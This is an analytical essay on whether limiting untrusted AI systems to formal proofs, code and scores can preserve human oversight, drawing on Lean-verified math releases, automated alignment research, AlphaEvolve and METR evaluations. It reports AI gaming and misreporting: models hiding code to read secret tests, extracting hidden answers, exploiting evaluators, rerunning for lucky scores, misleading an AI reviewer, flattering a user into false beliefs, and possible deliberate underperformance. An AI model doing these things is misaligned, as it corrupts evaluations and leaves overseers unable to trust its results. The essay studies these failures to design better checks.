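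Buzzard scanned the Lean code for commands that might damage his computer. He then confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and claimed what it should, and that Lean accepted the proof. This took him less than five minutes, according to the Xena Project post. He had once spent a week working hard on the same question. Few readers could have checked the proof so fast, since Buzzard is an expert on both the mathematics and Lean, and he helps maintain Mathlib. Counterexamples also suit this kind of answer unusually well, because a counterexample is a particular object that people can examine by hand to see how it works, while a general theorem gives them no such object.

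### A proving tool that found a mistake in prose

Buzzard also used AI to write an explanation. He is formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed the basic theory of a class of group schemes, so he gave Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers and asked them to write an exposition together. He read the result and passed it to a company called Logos to test its proving tool. The next day Logos told him that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample. Buzzard looked again and found that the exposition described a standard construction wrongly, which he had missed on his first reading.

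In the Xena Project post, Buzzard remarks that the tool proved the argument wrong rather than just reporting that it couldn't verify it. That is far more useful, because a mathematician who can't follow a step doesn't know whether the fault is hers, but anyone with the right training can check a counterexample. An AI limited to formal output could have given him the same warning.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in The Conversation's *Matematicalipse* that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of OpenAI's later results. The model called at least one of the most prominent a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee doesn't report that it found a mistake, so readers can't tell whether it had detected a real problem or only judged the claim implausible.

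### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI published ten more results around the beginning of August. According to Scientific American, experts who read the nearly 250 pages of prose found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least ten years. Lean can't detect a missing citation, and a reader with only the Lean files would have found it much harder to notice the borrowed ideas.

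In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, accompanied by a version in Lean. Many people assumed that the Lean version verified the paper.

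Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the informal proof it was translated from is correct. In their first example, a user wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, but the user's own proof was still wrong.

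OpenAI's paper and its Lean code differ in a similar way. At one point the paper bounds a solution's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code also proves a different bound for another estimate, by a substantially different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

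Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is quite plausible, but it means that someone who studies the paper may not learn why the verified theorem is true. If the same thing happened with a less honest system, the Lean file could lead readers to trust prose that nobody had checked.

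### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results, most of them from a single unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it found something worth publishing for roughly one in eleven. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Zvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI prompted the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open.

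One paper claims that two n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Another claims a large advance towards the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi notes that the multiplication method isn't yet faster in practice.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same percentage at the end of November. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

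The first errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Zvi points out that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and some to state the conditions more clearly.

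That makes 17 manuscripts with known problems, or about 2.4%. Zvi argues that the real number can't be much higher, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, but they can find mistakes only in papers they can read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told journalists that some of the papers were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was less negative, and thought the papers he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

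Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Requiring formal proofs would have kept the withdrawn papers out of the release, along with more than half of the main results. Mathematicians would have had far less to check, but by Sutherland's estimate they would also have lost many results that are probably sound.

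Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing theorem was too hard or someone chose to hold it back. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, because some were very specific and others went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the suspicion is right, a model has already helped decide what mathematicians read about, and checking its proofs would not limit that influence.

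### How specialists have used the results

It can take days to turn an AI's proof into something people can use. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) recounts that GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture on 27 September. Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, and a colleague spent ten days working out why it was correct and rewriting it. Kogler then saw that OpenAI had just published a proof of the same conjecture. He posted his own paper four hours later and says that it is much better.

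If every family of results took two people ten days, one pair would need about ten years for all 372, and a hundred pairs would need less than six weeks. Mathematics has enough specialists for that, so the backlog is manageable if they want to do the work. However, one case is weak evidence for the average time, and the hardest papers will surely take longer.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 20 Fields medallists signed a statement against solutions that have no connection to human understanding, and over 8,000 other people have since supported it. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții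 complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

Tao compares the effect to a film spoiler, because people who know that a problem has a solution can't explore it with the same richness. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, says the release has undermined research programmes that young mathematicians had built. Bañuelos adds that a young researcher can't be sure whether a problem is closed, because an unchecked solution may fail later. Such a researcher may drop an open problem or spend years on one that has already been solved.

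This influences people without persuading them. An oracle that reported only "proved" would have much the same effect, and a Lean proof would have a stronger one, because nobody could then hope that the solution was wrong. The Lean proof would at least end the uncertainty that Bañuelos describes.

OpenAI has taken some steps to help people understand the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families and will pay for workshops on the most important results. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study called the release the start of a process and said people need time to fit the work into existing knowledge. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI followed much of the group's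 advice but left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

### Discoveries that existed only in prose

Prose can also convince people that they have a theorem when they don't. The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no advanced mathematical training. Over about three weeks of conversation in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

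Professional mathematicians face a milder version of the same problem. In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor says that when she asks a chatbot whether a technical conjecture is true, it often replies with a clear argument. These arguments are usually right on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she tried made the same subtle mistake about one theory, which she noticed because she is an expert.

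A demand for a formal proof would catch most such mistakes, but it would help an amateur much less. Someone with a vague new theory first has to say exactly what it claims, and trying to do so might be enough to show that it claims nothing. But the chatbot can write the statement too. It could produce this:

```lean
theorem new_law_of_time : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

Lean would accept the file, and someone who can't read Lean would see a theorem with an impressive name and the usual blue check marks. A less obvious version could be thousands of lines long.

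Eric Vergo, a former engineer, showed in Buzzard's thread how easily someone could get into this position. He spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code, a programming tool, to prove a known relationship between two topics in algebra, and was deliberately as careless as he could be. He ended up with more than 3,000 lines of Lean that compiled, along with a research paper and an attractive website, both of which had broken links and wrong citations. Vergo didn't think the formal statement was wrong, but he admitted that he couldn't tell, because it used mathematics he had never seen before. Someone whom a chatbot has been praising for weeks may not realize that they can't tell.

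Buzzard doubts that better standards would reach such people. He said in Rute's thread that they won't read any guidance and will believe a model trained to flatter. Rute was a little more hopeful about outsiders who want to get things right, and said that most cranks can't get their Lean files to compile.

Demanding a formal proof does protect everyone else from having to read or refute a claimant's arguments. Around the end of 2025, a man named Budden claimed to have a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations are well behaved, the opposite of what OpenAI would later announce. Freeman (2026) records in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* that when a newcomer asked where Lean users were discussing the claim, a regular replied that there was little to discuss without the promised file.

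A claim of discovery can be false even when the mathematics is correct. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems, and Bloom pointed out within days that it had only found solutions that others had already published. Formal proofs of all ten would have passed every check and made the claim seem even more credible. Mentat says that the executive who made the claim deleted his post.

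### Getting the explanation back

If people accept only formal proofs, they may still be able to recover the ideas afterwards. They can read the proof themselves, as Kogler and his colleague did with a prose proof, but few would want to study 1.2 million lines of Lean. A second AI could read it for them.

Something like this happened by accident. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists decided to withhold the 1,147-page paper until they were convinced it was correct, but later released the Lean code. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University. He concludes that keeping the original paper secret no longer serves any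 purpose.

The code also helped Woit correct OpenAI's description of its work more specifically than he could have with only the press release. OpenAI had said that the work included the existence part of a famous prize problem. Woit points out that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the kind of proof OpenAI found, which shows that a suitable limit exists but doesn't establish the properties the theory should have. The physicists have supported the result itself, and Woit objects to how OpenAI described it.

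Woit doesn't say whether the new documents are accurate, and speed is no evidence that they are. Models that silently change an argument when they translate it into Lean could easily do the same when they translate Lean into prose. The Lean kernel can't detect such changes because it can't compare a proof with a description of it. But people can test an explanation piece by piece. A prover can try to refute each of its claims, as the Logos tool did with Buzzard's exposition, and another model can compare the explanation with the code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about a lemma that worried them in the Navier–Stokes paper, it found the mismatch with the Lean code in less than four minutes and pointed to the relevant lines. This doesn't show that it would have found the problem if they had given it the whole paper without singling out the lemma.

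A second AI that explains the proofs brings back some of the persuasion that the restriction removed. It can't make people believe a false theorem if they read the formal statement themselves instead of relying on the explanation for what it says, and the theorem is still true even if the AI invents a reason why it holds. But the AI can mislead people about which step matters, how important the result is, and what to try next. Those are the main things people want an explanation for, and refuting individual claims won't catch a misleading choice of emphasis.

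If the untrusted AI or another instance of the same model writes the explanation, the users may as well have let it write prose from the start. Publishing the AI's reasoning raises the same problem. In Buzzard's thread, Tao said that the intermediate attempts of AlphaEvolve, a Google system, had in some ways interested him more than its final results. Such records from an untrusted AI would give it as much room to persuade as a paper would.

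A weaker model that people have more reason to trust would be a better choice for explaining the proof, because it only has to describe a proof it can consult at every step, not find one. Removing names and comments from the file first would give the AI that wrote the proof fewer ways to pass instructions to the weaker model. The weaker model may still fail to understand the hardest proofs, which would leave the mathematician with a theorem she can use but no idea why it is true.

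## The record from AI research: code and measured results as outputs

A theorem without an explanation disappoints many mathematicians, but AI researchers are used to unexplained results. They often adopt a training method because it scores better, long before anyone can explain why. Much of their work also produces a program and a set of measurements, so a ban on free prose should hinder them less than it hinders mathematicians. How much less depends mainly on whether someone has already built a good test for what they want.

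### Alignment failures that have benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run by Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. The ten target failures all have public tests. Four concern honesty: deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, making claims a source doesn't support, and concealing uncertainty. The others are complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, social bias, violating privacy, and reward hacking.

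For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and wrote a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then ran the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

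(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

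Chen and colleagues kept an additional benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped under Petri, a tool that tests a model in staged conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A laboratory that accepts only scores therefore needs several different tests of the same failure.

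The comparison with people is less conclusive. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

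But the researchers got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about two points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about five points too high. Picking the best score therefore can't explain a lead of 65 points, but the researchers' lack of a second attempt might explain much of it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. If the researchers had seen that result, they would surely have changed something. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

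They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is encouraging for restricted output, because in the second group the AI supplied the idea itself and delivered it as a working program. People mainly contributed the benchmarks.

The work's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the ten failures more fairly, since other people had already learned to measure them.

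### The prose behind the programs

The agents also wrote a lot of text:

| Part of the work | Form | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of earlier research | Prose | The agents |
| Mini-paper on each method | Prose and formulas | An AI monitor, and people who want to understand the method |
| Training program | Code | An AI monitor and the computer that ran it |
| Trained model | Billions of numbers | The evaluator |
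| Benchmark results | Scores | The agents and people |
| Forum posts | Prose, code and scores | The other agents |

A strict ban on prose would leave the program, the model and the scores. People would mainly lose the mini-papers, which they need because the agents produced 1,601 methods and nobody could work out what each one did by rerunning it. An agent had to write its mini-paper before training began, so it couldn't make up a justification to fit the result. A fixed form could record the training objective, data source and settings, but not the reasons for expecting the method to work.

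The agents seem to benefit from prose as well. In tests on sycophancy, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from one run, and the forum also carried code and scores, so the text may not have been what helped. A laboratory could let the agents keep writing to one another as long as no person read the messages. That would protect the staff from persuasion but give untrusted agents an easy way to coordinate, which was the weakness in Christiano's scheme.

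Trained language models are a problem for a rule against persuasion, because an AI barred from writing to people could train another model that does. Chen and colleagues' rules make this harder by barring the agents from using their own writing, or that of any stronger model, as training data. About three quarters of the methods drew on the target model's own answers.

In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best-performing data was about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. A person could read that many, but they are free text, so a laboratory with a strict rule against free text would have to make an exception for them.

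A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer (some cases involved more than one kind). One agent planned to imitate a forbidden benchmark and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Banning prose would have prevented the attempts to mislead the reviewer, but the only cheat that reached the top three on a leaderboard was a lucky rerun, which needed no prose. Averaging the scores of identical submissions would be a better defence against reruns.

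### Research questions without a benchmark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no ready-made score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to Claude Opus 4.8, and separate computing resources for experiments.

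The agents did all the engineering the research required. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce every result. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but they didn't have to fix the experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

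The graders nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the work on personas, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this "a huge leap". Both graders found the writing dense and hard to follow.

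The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

A score would have shown some of these faults. For the question about tables, people could have written an evaluator that counted the real changes a detector caught and the false alarms it raised. The agent's six approaches would have scored badly, and everyone would have known that the question was still open. A ban on prose would even have helped here, by keeping the six measurements and removing the unsupported conclusion. But the agent had tested its ideas mostly on artificial changes it had created. If it had also chosen the data for the score, the score would have had the same weakness, and only somebody who asked where the data came from would have noticed.

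The question about personas is harder to score. For example, a program can score long-windedness by counting words from a fixed list, but the count may rise because the model has changed the subject, so even an accurate count may not measure the trait. The agent's own AI reviewer raised this problem.

It is unclear whether AI reviewers could substitute for a benchmark. The agents' internal reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

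Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. These were honest failures in the kind of work where *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The graders noticed these failures, but they had spent months on the same questions, and a laboratory will rarely have such a reviewer for a new question.

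Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the experiment's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent found and used a real dataset. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

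### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve comes closer to restricted output than either of these experiments. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator program that scores each candidate. A language model writes altered versions of the better candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. At the end the user receives the best program and its score.

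Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one such program, a rule for scheduling work in data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Another made an important calculation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The system also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for multiplying matrices. That change had to pass checks that the circuit still gave correct results before it could go into a chip. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a later circuit design as counterintuitive, but Google built it into its next chips.

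Mathematicians have used the system to look for objects with extreme properties. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have found any one of the results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two.

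These problems suit restricted output because the answer is an object that software can check. For instance, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Anyone can calculate the distances and confirm that at least 593 are possible. Showing that 594 are impossible would take a proof, which this kind of search doesn't produce.

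Mathematicians were able to take some ideas from AI outputs without an explanation. In one problem, AlphaEvolve built a set of points from complicated surfaces. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones, added ideas from probability and found a better construction, which Terence Tao then developed into a separate paper. In a related problem, another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a prose proof that a three-dimensional construction worked for infinitely many cases, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check the prose. A ban on prose would have left them with a promising program but no proof that it always worked.

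### How programs exploit an evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of solutions. One source of loopholes was that the evaluator tested a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, even though it is −¼ at x = ½.

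In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were common, and one mathematician said that often, when the system seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". In one case the system created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so the evaluator's length check returned a false value. An AI critic checked for known loopholes before each experiment began, but new ones still appeared during the search.

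The mathematicians seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They looked at the objects the programs produced, pictures of those objects, how the scores progressed and short summaries written by an AI. The summaries are free prose, and an AI assistant usually wrote the code that drew the pictures, so someone who distrusts the system would do better to draw the raw object with their own software.

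The mathematicians usually didn't get the evaluator right at the first attempt either. One wanted to cut a set of edges with as few planes as possible, but a score that only counted planes didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The mathematician suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try incomplete solutions but would still favour complete ones. Partial credit makes the search easier, but it can also reward useless solutions. Users typically ran a short experiment, saw what went wrong and changed the evaluator before committing to a longer one. This narrows the specification gap without any explanation from the AI, as long as the failures are visible in the results.

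### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The test has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

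When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the contents of secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

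| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest, nearly seven weeks of work, is at least 24 times the lowest, and people would get it if they trusted the automatic scores. The programs GPT-5.6 Sol submitted were enough to produce that figure, without the model having to argue that it could do that much work.

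METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

People who want to catch this kind of cheating may need some of the prose they would otherwise ban. Chen and colleagues' monitor read the agents' private reasoning, where several openly described what they were doing. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models to make such reasoning look better, since that training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

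### Proved, tested and read

A rule that permits "code" covers three very different kinds of assurance, which rank as follows when people don't trust the author:

| Code that people have | What they know | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | It meets the specification for every input the proof covers | The specification, the checker and everything outside the proof, such as the compiler |
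| Tested | It passed on the inputs they tried | That the tests cover the important cases, measure the right thing and are out of the program's reach |
| Only read | A reader found nothing wrong | The reader's skill and attention, and that the author didn't write the code to mislead |

Very little AI research can reach the top row. People can specify what a multiplication circuit must do, but nobody has a formal definition of deception, so nobody can prove that a training method removes it. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore tested rather than proved, however carefully they designed the tests. Even so, this is the sort of checkable work that Carlsmith is most optimistic about handing to AIs.

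Some mathematical results can move up a row, because a complete and exact check of a particular object proves a claim about that object. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found Ramanujan graphs, which are unusually well-connected networks, with up to 163 nodes and properties that improved on earlier results. It stresses that these results come with proofs of correctness. A language model's score on a few hundred questions can't become a proof this way, because people want to know how the model will behave on all the questions that weren't in the test.

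The cases above suggest that tests are harder to exploit when people write the evaluator themselves and run it where the AI's program can't read or change it. It also helps to keep at least one test entirely secret, as Chen and colleagues did, and to rerun the winning method on fresh data. A function such as x(x − 1) would probably fail a new test that used different points. None of this helps if every test measures the wrong thing, as the word list does when it counts a change of subject as long-windedness.

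Reading the code is the least reliable method on its own. In earlier experiments, training a model to pass easy tests made people more likely to accept its wrong programs. But a reader can notice faults that tests don't detect. A program that redefines length may get an excellent score, but the line that redefines it looks suspicious to anyone who finds it. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents left an access token, a kind of password, in its files, which wouldn't have affected any result. Cleaning the file before it is read, as with proofs, stops the AI from using comments and names to explain away a suspicious line.

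Scores help people decide which methods to read. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,601 of the agents' methods would take about 267 hours, while reading the winning method for each of the ten failures would take less than two. A successful exploit would also show up among the winners, since the purpose of cheating is to get a high score. But an AI that wanted to hold research back would submit a mediocre method in place of a good one it had found. The code would contain no exploit and the score would be accurate, so people who read the winning programs would find nothing wrong.
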